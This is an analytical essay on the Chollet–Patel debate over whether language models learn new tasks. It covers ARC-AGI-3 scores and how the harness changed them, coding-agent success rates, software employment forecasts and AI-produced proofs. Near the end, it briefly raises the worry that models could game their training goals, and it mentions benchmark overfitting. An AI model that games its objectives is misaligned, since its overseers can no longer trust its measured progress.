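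Even a program without a neural network can solve some of the harder puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, which looks for short programs that compress a puzzle's grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries of 2025, but those entries were scored on the private puzzles, which may not be equally hard. When they combined AlexNot with NVARC's neural system, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This fits Chollet's advice to combine program search with neural networks.

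### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and makes one move at a time. Each move is a press of one of up to five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

In an invented example, one key moves a blue shape to the right until it hits a wall. Touching a yellow cell rotates the shape, and the level ends when the shape fits into an outline. The next level might have two shapes that move together. Someone who noticed only that the key moves the shape would not know what to do with the shape.

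ARC Prize set up a small game studio and built 135 of these games. It published 25 and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for the contest. It made the hidden games harder and designed them to work in different ways, so practice on the public ones should help less. The designers judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This test is a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring similarity by program length.

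Ten members of the public tried each game at a test center in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score depends on how many moves the AI makes compared with people:

```
level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²
```

The AI's score for a level is the number of moves a person needs divided by the number the AI takes, squared, with a maximum of 115%. If a person needs 10 moves and the AI takes 20, the AI gets 25%. If it took 100, it would get 1%, though in practice ARC Prize stops the AI at five times the human number to save money. Squaring the ratio penalizes trying moves at random until something works.

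Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that finishes the first three levels with twice as many moves as a person therefore scores

```
0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 10%
```

The human baseline for each level is the median performance among people who finished it. Those who got stuck don't affect it, so an average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records of people playing the public games to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because the scoring takes away a third of the points from someone who finishes all but the last of five levels.

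### Below 1%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the commercial models, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%.

The scoring is harsh, but it doesn't explain results this low. A model that finished only the first level of each five-level game, using twice as many moves as a person, would have scored 1.7%. The first levels are designed to be easy, and the models couldn't reliably finish even those.

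In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined what went wrong in 160 runs. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They often noticed what a move had done but didn't turn it into a general rule. Sometimes they beat a level without learning how the game worked, so the success didn't help them on the next level. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training, which is the error to expect if models fetch stored programs and the right one isn't in memory. At this point, the results seemed to strongly support Chollet's view.

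### Why the harness matters

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI thought this was strangely low for a model that could finish *Pokémon FireRed*, and found that much of the problem was in the harness, the software that gives a model its inputs, memory and tools during a test.

ARC Prize's harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold no more than 42 screens, and a longer game would push out the earliest ones.

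OpenAI ran the public games again, but this time it kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and had the model summarize older material when the record got too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. ARC Prize tested it on the hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's own harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and summarized long records. The table takes the result for the setting with no reasoning from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and the other results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

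| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | – | 96.7% | – | – |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves. It also raised the score a great deal with the standard harness but hardly changed it with the adapter.

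### Is the difference a fact about the model or the test?

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in ChatGPT. The standard harness removed that reasoning after each move. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that the person couldn't reason. A low score on the standard harness therefore partly measured how well a model could cope without its earlier reasoning.

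ARC Prize had a good reason for keeping special harnesses off its main leaderboard at launch. Researchers at Duke University had built one while looking at a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a score partly measures the work of the people who built the harness. But this objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, because it stores the model's reasoning and contains no strategy for playing games, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its products.

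The title of Constantin's article goes too far in the other direction, because Astra did much better than Sol with either harness. With the standard one, Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games and Sol scored 7.8%. With the other, Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games, while Sol, with similar settings, reached only 38.3% on the easier public games. Constantin is right, though, that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes the two harnesses and exaggerates the improvement.

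OpenAI's explanation is also incomplete. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 96.7% with the adapter. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from keeping a better record of the game.

Other researchers also found that keeping a good record helps. Faisal reports that the 2026 paper prize went to Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and colleagues. Their system keeps a complete history of the model's observations and actions, which the model searches with code. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, uses a similar external log. Its developers cite research in which using such a log took 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than specialized harnesses with about the same scores.

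The standard harness still has its uses. It treats every company's model alike, and nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. Deciding what to write down is also a real skill. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. These are the latest ones, from the December announcement:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
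| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness matters less for a stronger model that can take good notes. Fable 5.2 scored higher with the standard harness than any other model, and its score is above OpenAI's estimate for the average person, although that estimate is for the public games.

Contest entrants on ARC-AGI-3 had to write their own harnesses and run everything offline. The leader in June, the company Tufa Labs, used an open model with 27 billion parameters that played by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the model perform worse, according to ARC Prize (2026). The company later won the contest with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

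### What does a good score show about learning?

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed. On average it used 51.7% fewer, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called this "effectively reaching human parity" in a statement that OpenAI published.

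This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that language models can't learn something new from a little experience. Astra played hidden games without instructions and needed less trial and error than people did. ARC Prize observed that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, which is close to what Chollet had called program synthesis. Astra also mostly avoided confusing new games with old ones, as models had done in the spring.

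But the score counts only moves. Between moves, a model can reason for any length of time, run code and discard plans without lowering its score. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or between $13 and $21 per game. People were still much cheaper, though Astra's prices could fall quickly, as o3's did.

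The score also leaves out training. Chollet's 2019 definition measures skill against both experience and prior knowledge. Counting moves is a reasonable way to measure the experience a player gains during the game, but it can't measure what the player had learned beforehand. An adult has perhaps played some video games and has spent decades moving objects around. A model may have practiced on millions of generated games, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a form of overfitting that the leaderboard should discount as far as possible. The published results don't show how much practice Astra had. The hidden games differ from the public ones, so heavy practice on imitations of the public games should have helped only somewhat, but it's hard to guarantee that the hidden games differ from everything a model has seen when it has trained on that much material.

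Astra can adapt to new tasks on the fly, as Chollet asked in the interview, at least within this kind of game. His stricter requirement, that a system adapt efficiently given everything it has already learned, remains untested. The small networks come closer to testing it because we know almost everything they trained on, but they score much lower.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but didn't claim it was AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of what people do. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas.

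Every version of ARC so far has used tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could create such tasks any more. Most people don't often come up with new ideas, so a test of invention may be hard for them too. If ordinary people fail ARC-AGI-4, it could still measure something important, but it would no longer measure the gap between people and AI that ARC was built to show.

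## Could systems that only memorize still automate most jobs?

About 28 minutes into the interview, Patel tried to move the argument from ARC puzzles to ordinary work. He asked at what point in the day a programmer at Google would have to do something that couldn't come from a stored template.

Chollet said that every person's day is full of things they haven't prepared for. His example was the interview itself, since Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. He said an LLM in a robot couldn't have done everything Patel had done that day. He compared LLMs to self-driving cars, which he said needed training for each city. A car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in London, where people drive on the left.

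Patel then imagined an LLM secretly replacing a remote programmer, and asked when the employer would notice. Chollet suggested sending the worker an ARC puzzle, but Patel wanted a test that was part of the job. A few minutes later, Patel cast himself as a new computer science graduate and asked when his boss would realize he was an LLM. Chollet answered, "Probably on the first day."

Ten minutes later, Patel described a hypothetical company that recorded every remote worker's screen and trained a model on the skills in the recordings. If the model then did all of their jobs, he asked, would that still be memorization? Chollet said it would. Memorization could automate almost anything, he said, "as long as it's a static distribution", meaning that the work doesn't change. Patel asked whether most jobs were like that. Chollet didn't quite answer, but he said that many jobs could potentially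 be automated this way and that this would be valuable, though it wouldn't be intelligence.

### Are these answers consistent?

A single new task could expose a system that only memorizes, even if the system could automate most of a job. Suppose a programmer does 20 small tasks a day, and 95% of them are routine. A system that can do only routine tasks has about a 36% chance of getting through a day without failing (0.95^20), and a 0.6% chance of getting through a five-day week. The boss would catch it almost at once, but it could still do 95% of the work if a person took over the rest.

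Chollet's self-driving example works the same way. A car that needs retraining for each city doesn't generalize well, but a company willing to retrain it can still automate driving one city at a time. So the more quickly and cheaply developers can retrain a model when a job changes, the less static the job has to be for the model to automate it.

Chollet's first answer is harder to defend as he worded it. He said that every hour of Patel's day contained more novelty than any LLM could handle. If that were true of working hours, almost no job would be static, which is hard to reconcile with his later agreement that many jobs could be automated. But much of the novelty in a person's day has no effect on their work. A remote programmer can sit in an unfamiliar room and write the same code. Patel wanted to know how much of the novelty does affect the work, and Chollet never gave an estimate.

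This matters for timelines because AI could transform the economy before it has intelligence in Chollet's sense, which is efficient learning of new tasks. Patel described AI workers producing trillions of dollars' worth of output, and Chollet didn't say that this would require intelligence. Someone could accept his whole case against LLMs and still expect them to replace many workers soon. Mass automation therefore wouldn't refute him, and testing his view requires more specific claims, such as the two he made about software.

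### What coding agents finish without help

Chollet said that software engineers were using LLMs to replace Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code to copy. He said that what they needed was "a database of code snippets". When Patel said that ChatGPT could write a program from a description, Chollet replied that it could if there were many examples of that program online.

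His description was reasonable for a chatbot in 2024. By 2026, programmers were also using coding agents, which are LLMs with software that lets them read files, run commands and test their own changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff used them. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Running time isn't the same as useful work, but looking up snippets wouldn't take that much of it.

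OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

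OpenAI warns that better agents may not account for the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. People learn what an agent is good at and stop giving it other tasks. The tasks also come from one company whose staff know these tools unusually well.

By these figures, Chollet's "first day" is still a fair guess for this kind of work. An agent with two tasks of two to four hours each would fail at least one of them on about 79% of days, if the failures were independent. But people also get stuck on tasks of this length and ask a colleague, so a failure wouldn't necessarily distinguish the agent from a person.

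It's less clear that novelty causes the failures. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Chollet would expect the task with the higher success rate to be more repetitive, and watching a training run probably is, but it may just be easier.

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply about 21% on six-hour tasks (0.46 × 0.46). The actual rate for the longer group is 35%. This rough comparison suggests that the agents nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others, rather than just becoming more likely to fail the longer they work.

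People also guide the agents a lot. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in roughly the first half of 2026 needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

The best evidence against the snippet description is less formal and comes from OpenAI. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Staff said the agents were very good at troubleshooting the company's internal systems. Those systems are private, so the agents couldn't have copied fixes for them from Stack Overflow. They may have applied debugging methods learned from public code, but a newly hired programmer does that too.

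OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training. They still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

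Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development in which its model Claude, under supervision, does most of a task from a broad prompt. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, so the figure is weaker evidence than a count of finished tasks.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and research with vaguer goals may not have sped up as much.

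### Will there be more software engineers in 2029?

Patel asked Chollet to imagine that all remote jobs like programming had been automated within five years. Chollet replied that there would be more software engineers by then, a forecast that can be checked in June 2029.

He linked it closely to his view of LLMs. If they could develop software for problems they had never seen, he said, "you would not need software engineers anymore." But the number of engineers also depends on how much software people want:

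```
engineers needed = software people want ÷ software each engineer produces
```

If agents double what each engineer produces, employment rises by half if demand triples and falls by half if demand stays the same. A very good database of code snippets could cause those job losses as easily as a machine that generalizes. So Chollet could be right about employment and wrong about LLMs, or the reverse.

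His forecast didn't specify a country, but the United States publishes detailed counts. The country had 1,654,440 software developers in May 2024, a month before the interview, according to *Software Developers salary*, a web page that reproduces Bureau of Labor Statistics data. By May 2025 the number had risen 2% to 1,687,890, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

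The increase is weak evidence about AI agents because the bureau combines six survey rounds over three years, and four of the six behind the 2025 figure took place before the interview. The count also leaves out the self-employed. Computer programmers, whom the bureau counts separately, numbered 92,230, so including them wouldn't change the total much.

Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly. Because their share grew, population growth doesn't explain the longer trend.

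The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to keep growing. In August 2026, its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projected a 10% increase, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, including the self-employed. The bureau expects demand to come from AI products, robotics, internet-connected devices and computer security. For developers and testers together, it also projects 10% growth, down from the 15% it had projected for 2024 to 2034.

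The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't project the years between its two endpoints (*Employment Projections*, 2026), so there is no official forecast for 2029, the year Chollet chose. A straight line between the endpoints would give about 1.79 million developers that year. Chollet's forecast therefore looks likely to come true if the official projection is roughly right, but that is a big assumption when the agents' success rates can double in seven months.

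The total also hides a change in who gets the jobs. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software job listings had risen by 15% while employment among young developers had fallen by 20%. Senior and AI-related jobs led the recovery in listings. Patel's example was a new graduate doing whatever the boss asked, and jobs like that seem to be the ones declining. AI may not be the only cause, but the figures are consistent with agents taking over routine work under the direction of experienced engineers.

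### Do models prove theorems that nobody had proved?

Most software resembles software that already exists, so a skeptic can suspect that an agent found a template. Research mathematics is a better test, because nobody has published the solution to an open problem. In the interview, Patel granted that models weren't coming up with new theorems the way the smartest people do, and thought this was because the models were too small. He added that most people can't come up with new theorems either.

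A forgotten paper may already contain the answer to a problem considered open. OpenAI's report on early scientific work with GPT-5 separates rediscovered results from new ones. OpenAI also called expert oversight "essential" in the report, because GPT-5 could produce plausible but false proofs and waste time on hopeless approaches unless someone corrected it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, it included summaries of the model's reasoning and formal versions of many of the proofs. Software can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the model or OpenAI about whether the conclusion follows. OpenAI has also announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Experts had already worked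 on these problems, so a lack of previous attempts can't fully explain the models' success.

The model produced the October results, but people probably chose at least the general direction and what to publish, since OpenAI had said a month earlier that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The results also needed checking. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day and made more corrections later in the month.

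The proofs that hold up are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can only retrieve what they have memorized, because a model can't retrieve a proof that doesn't exist yet. The model may well have used familiar techniques, but so do mathematicians, as Chollet acknowledged. Combining known techniques into a new argument is program synthesis in Chollet's sense, and he had told Patel that LLMs weren't doing that.

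The proofs don't show how efficiently the model learned, and they come from a field where software can reject a wrong answer. A programmer's boss often can't say exactly what a correct program would do, so a failure is harder to notice.

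## How have Chollet and Patel changed their views since?

During 2025, Chollet became more impressed with language models and Patel became less so. Chollet accepted that the new reasoning models could adapt to unfamiliar problems, while Patel argued that models couldn't learn on the job. In 2026, both found progress faster than they had expected, but they still disagreed about how AI would acquire the abilities it lacked.

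### Chollet and Knoop after o3

In January 2025, a month after o3's ARC results, Chollet and Knoop announced Ndea, a company that aims to combine deep learning with program synthesis. Chollet had suggested this combination in 2017 and again to Patel, so his research plan was the same as before o3. But he had changed his opinion of existing systems because he thought o3 could adapt on the spot to new tasks, which was the ability he had asked for in the interview. This is the clearest case of either man changing his mind because of evidence he had named in advance.

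According to The Decoder, Chollet described a shift toward "test-time adaptation" in a 2025 talk, meaning that a system modifies itself to solve the problem it is given. He applied the term to test-time training, which changes a model's weights, and also to long chains of thought, which don't. This was a looser standard than the one he used in the interview, where he complained that an LLM's weights stay frozen while it answers. The looser standard was sensible because a model can keep what it learns in its written reasoning.

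Chollet's remaining criticism became narrower. Chollet (2025) wrote in the abstract of a workshop talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". In 2024, he had made a similar criticism of LLMs in general. Fewer people disagreed with the narrower version, since Patel's optimistic friends had never thought that pre-training alone would be enough.

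In his review of 2025 for ARC Prize, Knoop ranked the new reasoning methods alongside the invention of the transformer. He thought AI could now reliably automate a type of task, without new science, if the model knew the subject well and its answers could be checked. But he said that AI reasoning depended on knowledge in a way that human reasoning doesn't, and that one of the missing ideas was how to separate reasoning from knowledge. He wrote that machines that adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovations were still "well within the realm of science fiction".

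Knoop seems to draw too sharp a contrast between people and models, which could differ only in degree. A doctor reasons better about symptoms than about car engines, and Chollet had agreed with Patel that people need stored knowledge to reason.

### Chollet's forecast for ARC-AGI-3

In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet predicted that AI would saturate it in about a year. He wrote that models did very poorly with a minimal harness, but that "numbers will go up fast" if the big AI companies targeted the test. After GPT-6 Astra's results in September, he said that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated. He also expected the new models to challenge views people had formed by using older ones. Commenters quoted both statements in a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex.

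His remark was about a benchmark, but some readers took it to be about AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that he had brought his AGI forecast forward, without giving an old or new date. It quoted only his words about progress being twice as fast.

Even for the benchmark, whether Chollet's forecast was too slow depends on the harness. Astra came close to a perfect score only with a harness that preserved its reasoning. No model had done as well with ARC Prize's standard harness by early December. If saturation requires that, the year Chollet forecast isn't over and he may turn out to be about right. He had also allowed for faster progress if companies targeted the test, so the early result could reflect a more capable model, more preparation, or both.

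Astra's efficiency is harder to reconcile with Knoop's expectations. In his 2025 review, Knoop looked forward to ARC-AGI-3 as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. Astra was more efficient than people by that measure. ARC Prize highlighted this result, but it defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, just as efficiently.

### Patel and learning on the job

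Patel explained his doubts in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. The models were moderately good at these tasks from the start, but he couldn't get them to improve with feedback as an employee would.

Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. He said nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. He put even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does while working.

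Chollet's complaint about frozen weights was mainly that a model couldn't adapt within a conversation, whereas Patel's was that it doesn't carry what it learned into the next one. Suppose Patel tells a model on Monday that he likes short paragraphs in his transcripts. It can follow the instruction for the rest of that conversation, and if it is a reasoning model it can work out why its first attempt was wrong. In a new conversation on Tuesday, it has none of this unless someone has saved it.

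Reasoning models addressed much of Chollet's complaint but very little of Patel's, which helps explain why Patel could be disappointed by models that impressed Chollet. Test-time training, as contestants used it on ARC, wouldn't have satisfied Patel either, because the lessons from one puzzle didn't carry over to the next. Chollet came closer to what Patel wanted in his 2025 talk, where he described a system that would write programs from reusable parts and add useful new parts to a shared library for use in later tasks.

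In the interview, Patel had pressed Chollet to admit that models could automate many jobs. A year later, Patel himself argued that a capable model still couldn't replace an employee.

Patel had not said in 2024 that difficulties like these would change his mind. He ran into them in his own work, which is a good reason to reconsider but a limited one, because his results depended partly on how well he had built the tools, and podcast production may not be typical of office work.

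### Patel's forecasts

Patel's predicted dates reflected his doubts only for a while. The July 2025 figure below comes from the show notes for his appearance on the Limitless Podcast.

| Date | Patel's forecast |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% chance of AGI by 2040 |
| June 2025 | 50% chance by 2032 of AI that learns on the job as easily as a person |
| July 2025 | 60% chance of AGI by 2040 |
| Earlier in 2026, as he recalled in November | Superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away |
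| November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 |

Patel (2026) uses "superintelligence" in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, so his forecast changed by even more than the difference in dates.

He expects it to happen in two stages. First, within a couple of years and possibly within months, AI will match the best human AI researchers. Automated research will then make so much progress in a single year that AI will soon match the best people in the other fields too. In a discussion with his general manager, Max Farrens, published eleven days later, he compared that year's progress to all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

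Some of his evidence is about AI research itself, including METR's and Anthropic's estimates of how much AI contributes to Anthropic's research. He also notes that the top 10% of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI agents a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This spending shows that researchers found the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

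Progress in mathematics seems to have influenced Patel at least as much. He had once asked Dario Amodei why LLMs, which know so much about so many fields, weren't connecting ideas to make discoveries, and he had granted in the interview with Chollet that models weren't coming up with new theorems. In 2026 LLMs were making such discoveries in mathematics, and an OpenAI model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. So this part of his change does rest on evidence that he had earlier said was missing.

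The evidence Patel had asked for in 2025 still hadn't appeared. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the discussion with Farrens, Patel (2026) said that models still lacked basic learning abilities, which made them less productive. He called GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He still thought learning on the job mattered, but he now thought that AI could automate AI research without that ability, and that the automated research would then produce it.

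Patel also credits three months of debates, on and off the podcast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people changing their forecasts in November in response to METR's report. They were reading the same evidence and talking to each other, so their agreement is weaker support for the new forecasts than independent agreement would be.

### Does AI still need a new idea?

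Patel starts from nearly the same premise as Knoop, that AI does best in fields that its training covers well and where answers can be checked. He thinks AI research is such a field. A researcher can test a change to pre-training by measuring how well the new model predicts text that wasn't in its training data.

AI research might even suit these models better than mathematics does. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less for AI companies, because they care whether a method works and don't need a theory of why. His example is the transformer. Researchers were already using its central mechanism, attention, before a 2017 paper introduced the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to Patel that someone could have invented it two years earlier.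 A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas might find the next invention of this kind.

Patel also paid for an experiment, carried out with Princeton student Jerry Han, that compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did, and most of the data improvements came from filtering and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too.

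The result is also relevant to the 2024 argument. It fits poorly with Chollet's statement after o3 that "architecture is everything". But a comparison of existing architectures can't show what a very different one would achieve, and Ndea is trying to build one.

Chollet and Knoop think AI still needs new ideas. If they are right, an automated laboratory could make thousands of small improvements to existing models and never produce one that learns as efficiently as a person. If Patel is right, the new ideas will mostly be combinations of old ones, as the transformer was. Chollet can't easily dismiss this possibility, because he believes new situations are mostly rearrangements of familiar elements.

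Patel has moved toward Chollet in one respect. In 2024, he argued that a large enough model would itself become general. Now he calls the models narrow and says that the learning methods generalize instead. For example, the transformer was designed for translation but also turned out to be good at generating images. Companies first developed reasoning training on school math and simple programming, then found it helped in many other fields.

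Chollet and Patel also want to measure similar things. In the discussion with Farrens, Patel suggested testing how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and ARC-AGI-3 tests nearly the same thing. He said that people's speed at this was a key difference between them and current AI. Astra had already needed fewer moves than people in ARC Prize's small, turn-based games, but people could still be much faster at learning a large commercial game.

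Farrens asked Patel about an objection from Cindy Wu, who had written on X that most of the work in making AGI is defining a goal that models can pursue without gaming it. Patel answered that real advances in intelligence improve many measures at once, so researchers needn't rely on any single one. ARC's history partly supports Wu's objection, since ARC Prize suspected overfitting even on its secret puzzles. An automated laboratory could also generate practice material for any published test much faster than people can design a new one.
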